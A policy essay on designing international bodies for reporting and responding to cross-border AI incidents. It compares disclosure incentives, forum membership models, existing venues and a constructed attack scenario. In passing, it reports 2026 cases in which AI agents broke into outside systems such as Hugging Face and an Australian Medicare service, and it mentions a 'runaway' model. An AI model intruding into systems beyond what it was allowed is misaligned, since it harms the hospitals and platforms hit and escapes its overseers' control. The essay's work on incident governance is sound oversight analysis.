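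On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such cases. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more work within 12, but it set no deadline for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases include those in which OpenAI may have to notify a third party, so an incident like the Medicare breach, where someone outside the company urgently needs to know, could have no deadline for publication.

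A rough calculation with invented figures shows why good intentions may not be enough to make companies disclose incidents. Suppose disclosure costs a company $20 million in legal fees, fines and lost business. If the company stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone finds out, in which case it pays the same $20 million plus a penalty for concealment. Silence costs less on average unless the penalty exceeds $180 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If legal protection cut the cost of disclosure to $5 million, the penalty would only need to exceed $45 million. A low chance of discovery is realistic, given what Kwon conceded in Sydney.

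### What protection would cost the victims

Australia may end up with both penalties and protection. Its review recommends exploring protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses, similar to the country's existing "Limited Use" rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes the recommendations. Under those rules, a company can tell the government's cyber agencies about an attack, and the agencies may use the information to respond but generally not to build a civil case against the company. Regulators can still use their own powers to demand the same facts. Australia has also introduced a duty to report ransomware, which the Department of Home Affairs' *Status of Horizon 1 initiatives* calls "no fault, no liability".

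Both schemes were designed for victims of attacks. A company that reports ransomware is usually the victim, so leniency toward it does little harm to others. But a developer that reports a break-in by its own model has harmed somebody else, who may want to sue.

How much the victim loses depends on what the law protects:

- If it protects only the statement, the hospital cannot quote the company's account in court but can still demand the logs. The case becomes slower and more expensive.
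- If the report is also secret, the hospital may never learn whom to sue, even though its own government knows.
- If reporting brings immunity, the hospital bears the loss itself unless the state or an insurance fund steps in.

Protecting only the statement looks like the best compromise. A hospital is better off with a report it cannot quote than with no report. Stronger protection is easier to justify for near misses, where nobody has a loss to recover. American aviation makes a similar distinction. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator then waives penalties for many inadvertent violations, but not for accidents or crimes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, also treats the choice between a regulator and another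 agency as the recipient of reports as an important part of the design. A forum with no power to fine anyone would have an advantage here, as long as its members did not pass everything on to agencies that can.

### Four ways to seat a company

When an airliner crashes abroad, the manufacturer's home state can send a representative to the investigation, with the manufacturer's engineers as the representative's advisers. Boeing's staff took part this way after a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. This method needs no new category of member and brings in people who know the aircraft. But when Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the American investigators objected that it paid too little attention to the crew's performance, and a suspicious reader could take that for the manufacturer's view. In the constructed case, B would hear from the company only through the government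 it suspects.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, admits companies in their own right. About a thousand companies, universities and other organizations take part in its technical work alongside 194 member states. These organizations pay dues and help draft standards, but only states vote at the conferences that decide on treaties. With this status, the company in A could answer B's engineers directly but could not block a recommendation. However, an AI forum should probably not copy the ITU's admission rules. A company normally needs its home state's approval to join, so A could keep out the main source of information about the incident.

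Private groups have votes at the International Labour Organization (ILO). Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate votes individually. Unlike the other three methods, this one could give victims a seat. An AI forum could split the non-government votes equally between developers and the hospitals, banks and software platforms whose systems AI agents break into.

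However, a bench with votes can obstruct a forum's work. In 2012, during a dispute over the right to strike, the ILO's employers would not agree on which countries' records a committee should examine, and the committee examined none that year. There are also far fewer frontier developers than employers, so the company whose incident is on the agenda might make up a fifth of its bench.

Companies can also stay outside and organize themselves, as they have done in the Frontier Model Forum. All its members signed the sharing agreement of March 2025. The forum had spent the previous year working out with their experts and lawyers what they could share, according to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories:

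- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" that get a model past its safeguards, or corrupted training data;
- threats, meaning people who try to get into a model or manipulate it, and the methods they use;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The categories fit the incidents of 2026 only loosely. They cover threats to models, but in June and July the models were the intruders. OpenAI might have reported what its agents did as a capability of concern, but Hugging Face and Services Australia are not members and would not have received the notice. The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that it was unclear how companies were using the agreement. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a later update from the Frontier Model Forum, says the group wants its practices to work alongside incident reporting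 where appropriate. Members of an industry body like this can exchange information that no company would put before twenty governments, but the body is poorly suited to taking questions from anyone harmed.

A forum can use more than one form of participation. Non-voting membership suits the warning desk, which needs developers to answer within hours. Victims also need to take part in a conference, where voting rights matter less because the meeting issues no ruling.

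### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, as part of a three-step plan to slow frontier AI development. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. METR and Redwood had reached OpenAI more than two weeks after the July break-in. An evaluator already inside the company could preserve logs from the first hour and would know the system before anything went wrong.

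How useful such an evaluator is to a foreign government depends on whom the evaluator may contact. An evaluator at OpenAI on 12 August might have read the Medicare finding that day, but Australia would have waited just as long if the evaluator's contract had allowed disclosure only with the company's consent. A forum could ask companies to add a clause to these contracts allowing an evaluator who learns of serious harm abroad to notify the convening body if the company has not done so within, say, three days.

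The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. It pays them itself and moves them after several years so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. An AI evaluator who hopes the company will renew their arrangement is less independent. A pledge by two chief executives also gives no government the right to enforce it.

### Chinese developers and open-weight models

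Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, is among the developers that reported misbehaving models months after the event, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. But the Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members, and a Chinese company could get into trouble at home for warning foreigners. Under rules in force since September 2021, companies must report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also bar them from giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organizations other than the product's maker. That winter the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months, after an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used worldwide, and told its American maintainers before anyone told the ministry.

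A seat for Chinese developers would therefore achieve little unless Beijing agreed on what they could say. The ILO had a similar problem when the Soviet Union joined in 1954. Western employers objected that Soviet factory managers were in effect government officials, and the United States cited the erosion of independent representation as one reason for leaving the organization from 1977 to 1980. Chinese AI companies are far more independent than Soviet factories were, and one of them, Zhipu AI, signed the safety commitments that 16 developers made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Even so, China may at first accept its developers only as advisers in its state delegation. American companies would then have to decide whether to accept seats of their own while their Chinese rivals only advised a government delegate.

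Many Chinese developers, and some American and European ones, publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it. If a criminal uses such a copy to attack a hospital, the developer has no logs of the attack and cannot revoke the criminal's access. The developer can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. A site that hosts the files can remove them, which stops new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies. In this case, nobody could carry out an agreement between governments and developers to stop a dangerous system.

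Investigators no longer have the developer's logs, but they can test the model on their own machines without anyone's permission. The developer can still help them identify its model and explain how it behaves. The home state, A, bears less responsibility, since publishing weights is legal in most places and A cannot know how everyone uses their copies. D bears more because, once warned, it is the state that can reach the servers.

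Whom the forum invites should depend on who controlled the running copy of the model. If a downloaded model disabled hospitals in countries B and C while running on machines rented from a cloud provider in country D, the forum should contact that provider first, because it knows who rented them.

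## Proposed bodies and existing venues

Nobody is currently responsible for making that call. Researchers, think tanks and officials have proposed international arrangements for AI incidents since at least 2021, but most proposals work out only one part, such as the rules or the messages.

### Rules for military machines

An early proposal covers only armed forces. In 2021, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability*, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It would set rules for drones and other autonomous military systems, mainly in the air and at sea. States could tell one another about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult when something went wrong, perhaps over a hotline. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but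 it would probably have to be in writing.

Horowitz and Scharre want rules that states or armies would harm themselves by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, gives its enemy a reason to fight to the end. For autonomous ships, a state could declare that they will fire back if attacked but never fire first. If every navy kept to this, no autonomous ship would start the shooting. But such rules fail when a new technology puts those who follow them at too great a disadvantage. Older laws of naval warfare protected the crews of captured ships. Submarines could not comply without surfacing, where they were easy targets, and in the First World War they attacked without restriction.

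The plan relies on other states being able to see what a machine does, even if they cannot read its code. A ship's behavior is easier to observe than software's. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the July attack but still did not know whose agents were behind it. Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals, and a developer could similarly give its agents a signature that a victim could look up. This would have saved several days in July if the agents had kept the signature. Someone who stole an agent would remove its signature, and an agent trying to hide might do the same.

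### Response teams and shared records

The workshop described by Shoker and colleagues in 2023 came closer to the civilian incidents of 2026. Participants suggested that sharing incidents might require a multilateral entity to collect reports from many parties, much as computer emergency response teams do for cyberattacks. They did not say who would belong to it or what powers it would have. They also left open what counts as an incident, why anyone would take part, and how parties could report accurately without exposing trade secrets or users' private data.

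The workshop divided incidents into dangerous new abilities, such as designing a biochemical agent, and large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. The Hugging Face breach fits neither category well, because nobody was misusing the agents and OpenAI was already testing their ability to attack computers. The eight questions from Gomez and colleagues suit such a case better because they concern harm and control.

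Shoker and colleagues point to tools that other industries use to protect secrets, including anonymous reports, trusted third parties and non-disclosure agreements. These tools work well for sharing lessons but less well for warnings, because a hospital under attack needs to know whose model it is dealing with. There has been the least progress on incentives, since in most places a company can still decide for itself whether to warn a foreign victim.

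The Future Society, a non-profit, published *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* in February 2026. The paper comes from a closed session at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and law. Thirty-six experts from 12 countries attended the session in London in December 2025, including people from governments, frontier developers, the OECD and several of the government institutes that test AI models. The recommendations had notable support among participants but were not a consensus.

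Under the proposals, international institutions would build shared records of incidents and secure channels for those that affect several countries, and the government institutes would agree on common protocols. The proposals do not include a new response body. Countries could keep different laws as long as their systems could exchange reports. Within each country, a trusted intermediary would collect sensitive reports from companies and agencies and pass on the lessons without names. Some participants also wanted coordinated enforcement, but others doubted that countries with different attitudes to risk would accept common standards.

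The Future Society also warns that many organizations have never tested their response plans. Staff may have forgotten their training, or AI may have changed so much that the procedures no longer apply. An international forum would have the same problem on a larger scale, because its duty officers would rarely deal with a real emergency. Regular drills would be a relatively cheap way to check whether the listed contacts answer.

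On 20 February 2026, former US diplomat Eileen Donahoe moderated a panel in New Delhi during the India AI Impact Summit. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), she said that "some have called for" an international incident response center, but did not say who. She asked Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, whether it should be a priority.

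Cormann replied that the most critical need was coordinated transparency and incident reporting. He said that a common reporting framework from the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that works through the OECD, "could evolve into" a response center. The center would coordinate alerts between governments and laboratories, and companies that reported in good faith would not face commercial or legal penalties. He did not specify the center's members, its budget or what would trigger its response. The OECD could not grant the legal protection itself, so each country would have to change its own law and decide how far to limit victims' right to sue.

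### Agreements drafted before a crisis

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, starts from the premise that governments may not agree on much until a disaster forces them to. It recommends having the text of an agreement ready beforehand. In calm times, negotiators would settle its scope, the main obligations and how to check compliance. They would also write separate modules for different kinds of crisis, such as an AI-designed pathogen or a failure of autonomous weapons, and governments would choose among them when a crisis occurred. Countries did something similar with the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had been ready for years before agreement was politically possible.

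International organizations could also write their own procedures without waiting for a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies prepare one for cross-border AI incidents. They also propose rapid-response teams of technical experts, starting with countries that already share intelligence. The teams would diagnose the problem, help contain it and advise governments.

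The history in the paper gives some reason to doubt that the constructed case would lead states to adopt a draft treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, all the major powers suffer equally, experts in the field already have standing, and institutions are in place. COVID-19 was large enough, but governments quarreled over its origin and blamed one another. In the constructed case, B and C are hurt, A is not, and B blames A. It is more promising that the victims are hospitals. The 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals, was narrow enough for technical experts to coordinate informally, although it changed British arrangements much more than international ones.

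A draft that nobody has adopted is also harder to agree on after an incident. Beforehand, a government does not know whether it will be the accuser or the accused, so it has reason to want fair procedures. Once accused, it will read every clause for its effect on the case. Governments could leave the harder obligations in draft, but they should adopt the rules on notice, evidence and the choice of investigators in advance.

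### Forums for governments

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, has proposed a new forum under the G20, the group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Under its undated proposal, *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, the forum would also admit other states that host a large AI developer, and the developers themselves would vote. The forum would write common standards that national regulators could adopt, and members would review one another's performance. One of its purposes is to let states discuss AI tools that interfere in another state's affairs, but the proposal includes no procedure for responding to an incident.

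Its voting rules would be awkward in a dispute. States together would have twice as many votes as companies, and a state's share would grow with the number of large developers on its territory. If half of the qualifying developers were American and each had one vote, the US government would have close to a third of all votes and American companies another sixth, nearly half in total. That may be acceptable for technical standards, but B would not accept a finding about an American model from such a body.

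The World Internet Conference, an organization based in Beijing, published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), which recommends a UN platform to share risk information, coordinate emergency responses and offer binding ways to settle disputes. Experts would handle routine risks, and senior political leaders would take over when a risk could affect whole systems. The proposal is Chinese-led but is not a statement of Chinese government policy. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax.

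Under one proposal, countries would act together in an emergency to suspend risky experiments, halt the use of a model or freeze the flow of money. The World Internet Conference cites WHO's emergency committee as relevant experience, but that committee has much less power. It advises WHO's director-general, who can declare an emergency and issue recommendations that governments are free to ignore. The committee was divided when it first met over the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the director-general declared an emergency a week later. An AI forum designed the same way could issue respected warnings but could not halt the use of a model.

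Another approach is to improve the equipment used for crisis communication. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, designed CATALINK as a secure message system for leaders in a nuclear crisis. It would supplement existing hotlines, connect more than two governments and keep working when other communications fail. Its designers favored open-source technology, which each government could inspect. The system could also carry messages about AI, but someone would still have to decide to send them. Shoker and colleagues add that crisis lines become more complicated with three major military powers, because one might exploit the communication between the other two.

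AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that works with governments in its region, focuses on the officials who would use such a system. Its crisis diplomacy work aims to prepare them to deal with one another in an AI emergency. This could help smaller countries that have no frontier developer and few specialists, though it would not create a new body. In the constructed case, C would benefit from an official who knew what to ask for.

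| Proposal | Who takes part | What sets it off | What it could do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous incidents agreement, CNAS, January 2021 | Militaries | An encounter or accident involving autonomous systems | Set rules; consult | Think-tank proposal |
| Response entity, Shoker and colleagues, August 2023 | Several parties, not specified | Left open | Collect and share incidents | Workshop suggestion |
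| Forum on AI Risk and Resilience, SCSP, undated | G20, other states with large developers, the developers | No incident trigger | Write standards; review members | Think-tank proposal |
| UN platform, World Internet Conference, November 2025 | UN members | Extreme risk, with no set threshold | Coordinate emergency measures; settle disputes | Expert recommendation |
| Shared records and channels, The Future Society, February 2026 | Governments, institutes, developers | Incidents that affect several countries | Exchange information under common protocols | Expert recommendation |
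| Incident response center, Cormann, February 2026 | Governments and laboratories | Not set | Coordinate alerts | Possibility raised by the OECD's head |
| Draft agreements and response teams, Wilkinson and colleagues, March 2026 | Willing states; allies first for the teams | Red lines agreed beforehand | Adopt a ready text; send experts | Think-tank proposal |
| CATALINK, Institute for Security and Technology | States, originally for nuclear crises | A leader decides to send a message | Carry messages | Design project |

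### Venues that already exist

A new body would need a host, or at least partners. The table compares four candidates.

| Venue | Members | United States | China | Technical staff | Closest link to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 193 states; 40 experts on the panel | Yes | Yes | The panel's experts, who have other jobs | Annual assessment of risks |
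| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI | 38 states; 44 in the partnership when it joined the OECD's work in 2024 | Yes | No | Policy and data specialists | Database of reported incidents; common reporting framework |
| G7 | Seven states and the EU | Yes | No | None of its own | Code of conduct that asks developers to share incidents |
| Network of government AI institutes | Ten founding members | Yes | No | Model testers in the national institutes | Joint testing |

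**The United Nations** has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others exchange views, and a scientific panel whose members serve as individuals, not as government representatives. The panel summarizes research and does not investigate events. Both bodies are limited to non-military matters, so B's claim that A's government ordered an attack on B's hospitals might fall outside their mandate, although the same break-in would fall within it if everyone agreed it was an accident. The panel's members could still be useful candidates to serve on an inquiry.

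**The OECD** is strongest on definitions and records. Its incident monitor gathers cases mainly from news reports, which is too late for containment. Under the G7's Hiroshima process, the OECD also collects reports from organizations on how they manage AI risks. Cormann told the New Delhi panel that 25 organizations in nine countries had submitted them. These reports make companies' practices easier to compare, but they describe policy and would not have alerted anyone in July. Cormann's suggestion of a response center appears to be the closest any of these venues' leaders has come to publicly proposing one.

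**The G7** has no permanent staff and its presidency rotates every year, but it can start projects that outlast a presidency. In 1997 its members and Russia agreed to set up a 24-hour network of contacts for computer crime, which dozens of other countries later joined. An AI version would need little more than a list of contacts, a common form and regular test calls, so a single summit could approve it.

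**The government institutes** know the most about frontier models. Their network, founded in November 2024, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Wilkinson and colleagues consider it the most viable host for rapid-response teams because the institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers. Japan's institute has published a response framework, AI-IRS, and The Future Society wants the network to make such frameworks consistent.

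Developers give AI safety institutes early access to their models voluntarily, partly because the institutes cannot punish them. The Future Society warns that enforcement powers would undermine this relationship, while Wilkinson and colleagues want the institutes to have a formal role in a crisis. Both aims could be met if an institute diagnosed the problem and a separate authority ordered any shutdown. The authority would then have to rely on a diagnosis it could not check, perhaps at short notice.

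The institutes would also need staff on duty at that hour. Covering all 168 hours of a week at one post takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and five or six once they take holidays and train. If 14 countries each set up a separate AI desk, they would need at least 70 people. National cyber response teams often have duty officers already, and it would be much cheaper for those officers to take the first call and wake an AI specialist when they need one.

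### The constructed case under three designs

The next table shows what three kinds of body might achieve in the constructed case. Its entries are estimates based on reasoning, not exercises. They assume that each body already has staff and rules, that B raises the alarm at hour 0, that the company cooperates, and that A keeps its intelligence files closed.

| | Technical response network | Standing diplomatic forum | Expert inquiry panel |
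|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 6 | C learns that its failure and B's are probably linked. D's cloud provider may have frozen the machines. | A has denied the charge to B, C and D together. All four know when they will meet. | The panel's office has asked the company and D to preserve evidence. |
| Day 3 | The company has probably recognized its model. Hospitals are sharing repair instructions. | The four governments have met. A may have offered access to the company's logs. | Members have their seats, and both sides have deposited fingerprints of their records. |
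| Month 2 | Developers and hospitals have a technical account of the break-in. | The parties have a record of what they accept and dispute, and perhaps some recommendations. | A report, or a late draft, explains how the model acted and what instructions it had. |
| Still missing | Whether A gave an order | An independent finding | Anything that only A's intelligence files could show |

The network can act quickly because its members do not need to know whose model is responsible. The attacking addresses can be traced to D's provider, which can freeze the machines under a standing agreement while the company is still searching its logs. But B may hesitate to send its data through a network that includes A's institute. B could send the addresses only to D at first, but that would delay C's warning.

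At hour 6 the diplomatic forum has produced little except a denial. It helps mainly by setting a date, because B's leaders can tell an angry public that A must answer questions in three days. This gives them more time, as the Dogger Bank commission did. The meeting also gives A a chance to offer the logs. If A refuses, or sends a delegate who is only allowed to read out a statement, the forum will probably have increased B's suspicion by day 3.

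The panel is almost useless in the first hours, and two months may be too short for its report. METR and Redwood were faster, but the company they worked with had already admitted its part. The inquiries into Dogger Bank and flight 007 all took longer. The two-month estimate therefore holds only if the company opens its files at once and the members agree on their questions by the end of the first week.

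In the earlier illustration, B starts with a 30% suspicion of A, and a "fair" examiner's report of an accident lowers it to 18%. Without A's intelligence files, the panel may be no better than that examiner, in which case B would still retaliate if its limit was 15%. But if A had already offered the company's logs at the forum, B's suspicion would have fallen to 14% before the panel began, and the same report would lower it to about 7%. This assumes that the offer and the report are independent pieces of evidence. On these invented figures, A's offer lowers B's suspicion slightly more than the panel's report does.

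One convening body could use all three designs in turn. The network would save the logs before anyone wiped the machines, the forum would agree on the questions on day 3, and the panel would start with evidence already collected. The handovers would need care, because engineers rushing to restore a hospital's systems can destroy traces that investigators want.

### If the United States or China stays out

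China is absent from every venue in the table that has technical expertise or close ties to developers. The United Nations includes both China and the United States, but in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the scientific panel, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. China supports the UN process and has also proposed its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry through international agreements, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to a model's weights and training. They wrote before the Hugging Face breach and before the two countries agreed on a channel for incidents, but neither event led to an offer to join a larger body.

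Most of a forum's work, such as sending warnings, freezing servers and attending conferences, would not require countries to give anyone access to model weights. Only the inquiry comes close to what China rejects, and investigators could often do without the weights if they had the logs and instructions. A forum could therefore let a state join the warning system without agreeing to inquiries, but the states most likely to face an accusation would also be the most likely to opt out.

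SCSP would seek China's participation even at the risk of deadlock, because China might otherwise gather other countries around rival rules. That is a reasonable argument for a body that writes standards, but deadlock is more dangerous in an emergency. A forum that needed the consent of both the United States and China to send a warning would be worse than one that included neither.

A forum could also start without the United States and China and let them join later. The Soviet Union did not join ICAO until 1970, more than two decades after it was founded, but was a member by the time ICAO investigated the downing of Korean Air Lines flight 007. Aviation was easier, though, because many countries had their own airlines and airports. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China, so a forum without them would consist largely of countries that an incident could harm but that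 have few developers of their own.

Such a forum would still have some use. If A stayed out, B and C could compare their records, and D could act against the servers. They could also invite the company directly, as Australia did with OpenAI. At the New Delhi panel, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states "don't always get to set the rules" because the technology comes from elsewhere, but she thought they could still act, for instance by working toward common safety standards. A developer that wants to sell to twenty countries has some reason to answer a question they ask together. The forum could not make A's government answer, and B would learn how the attack worked but not who, if anyone, had ordered it.

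The forum could also work alongside the US–China channel. If Washington told Beijing about a runaway American model, it could simultaneously send the forum a shorter notice that left out details it would share only with another major power. A third country would then no longer depend on Washington or Beijing to pass on the news.

### The risk of duplication

A new body would join several that already do related work. Cyber response teams circulate warnings, the Budapest Convention's contacts preserve data, the Frontier Model Forum connects developers, and the OECD classifies incidents. Developers already answer to many government agencies, and another report would take engineers away from the incident. Wilkinson and colleagues also find that crises usually activate existing mechanisms and seldom lead to new ones.

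None of these bodies can receive an alert from B's hospital, contact both the company in A and the provider in D, and then appoint investigators whom B would believe. A small secretariat could do this under standing agreements with those bodies. It might need 10 to 12 people to staff two posts at all hours, plus a few more to run drills and maintain the list of investigators. It would not need its own laboratory or definition of an incident. It would save companies work only if governments accepted one shared notice in place of their separate forms, which would require changing several national laws.

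Overlapping bodies also let each party choose the one that suits it. A might take the dispute to the institutes' network, where its own experts sit, while B went to the United Nations. Each could then call its own process legitimate, and the two processes might reach different findings. Giving the lead to whichever body received the first report would encourage A to report early to a friendly one. Letting the affected states choose would be safer, but B and C would have to agree on a single body, and investigators would still need A's permission to enter the company.
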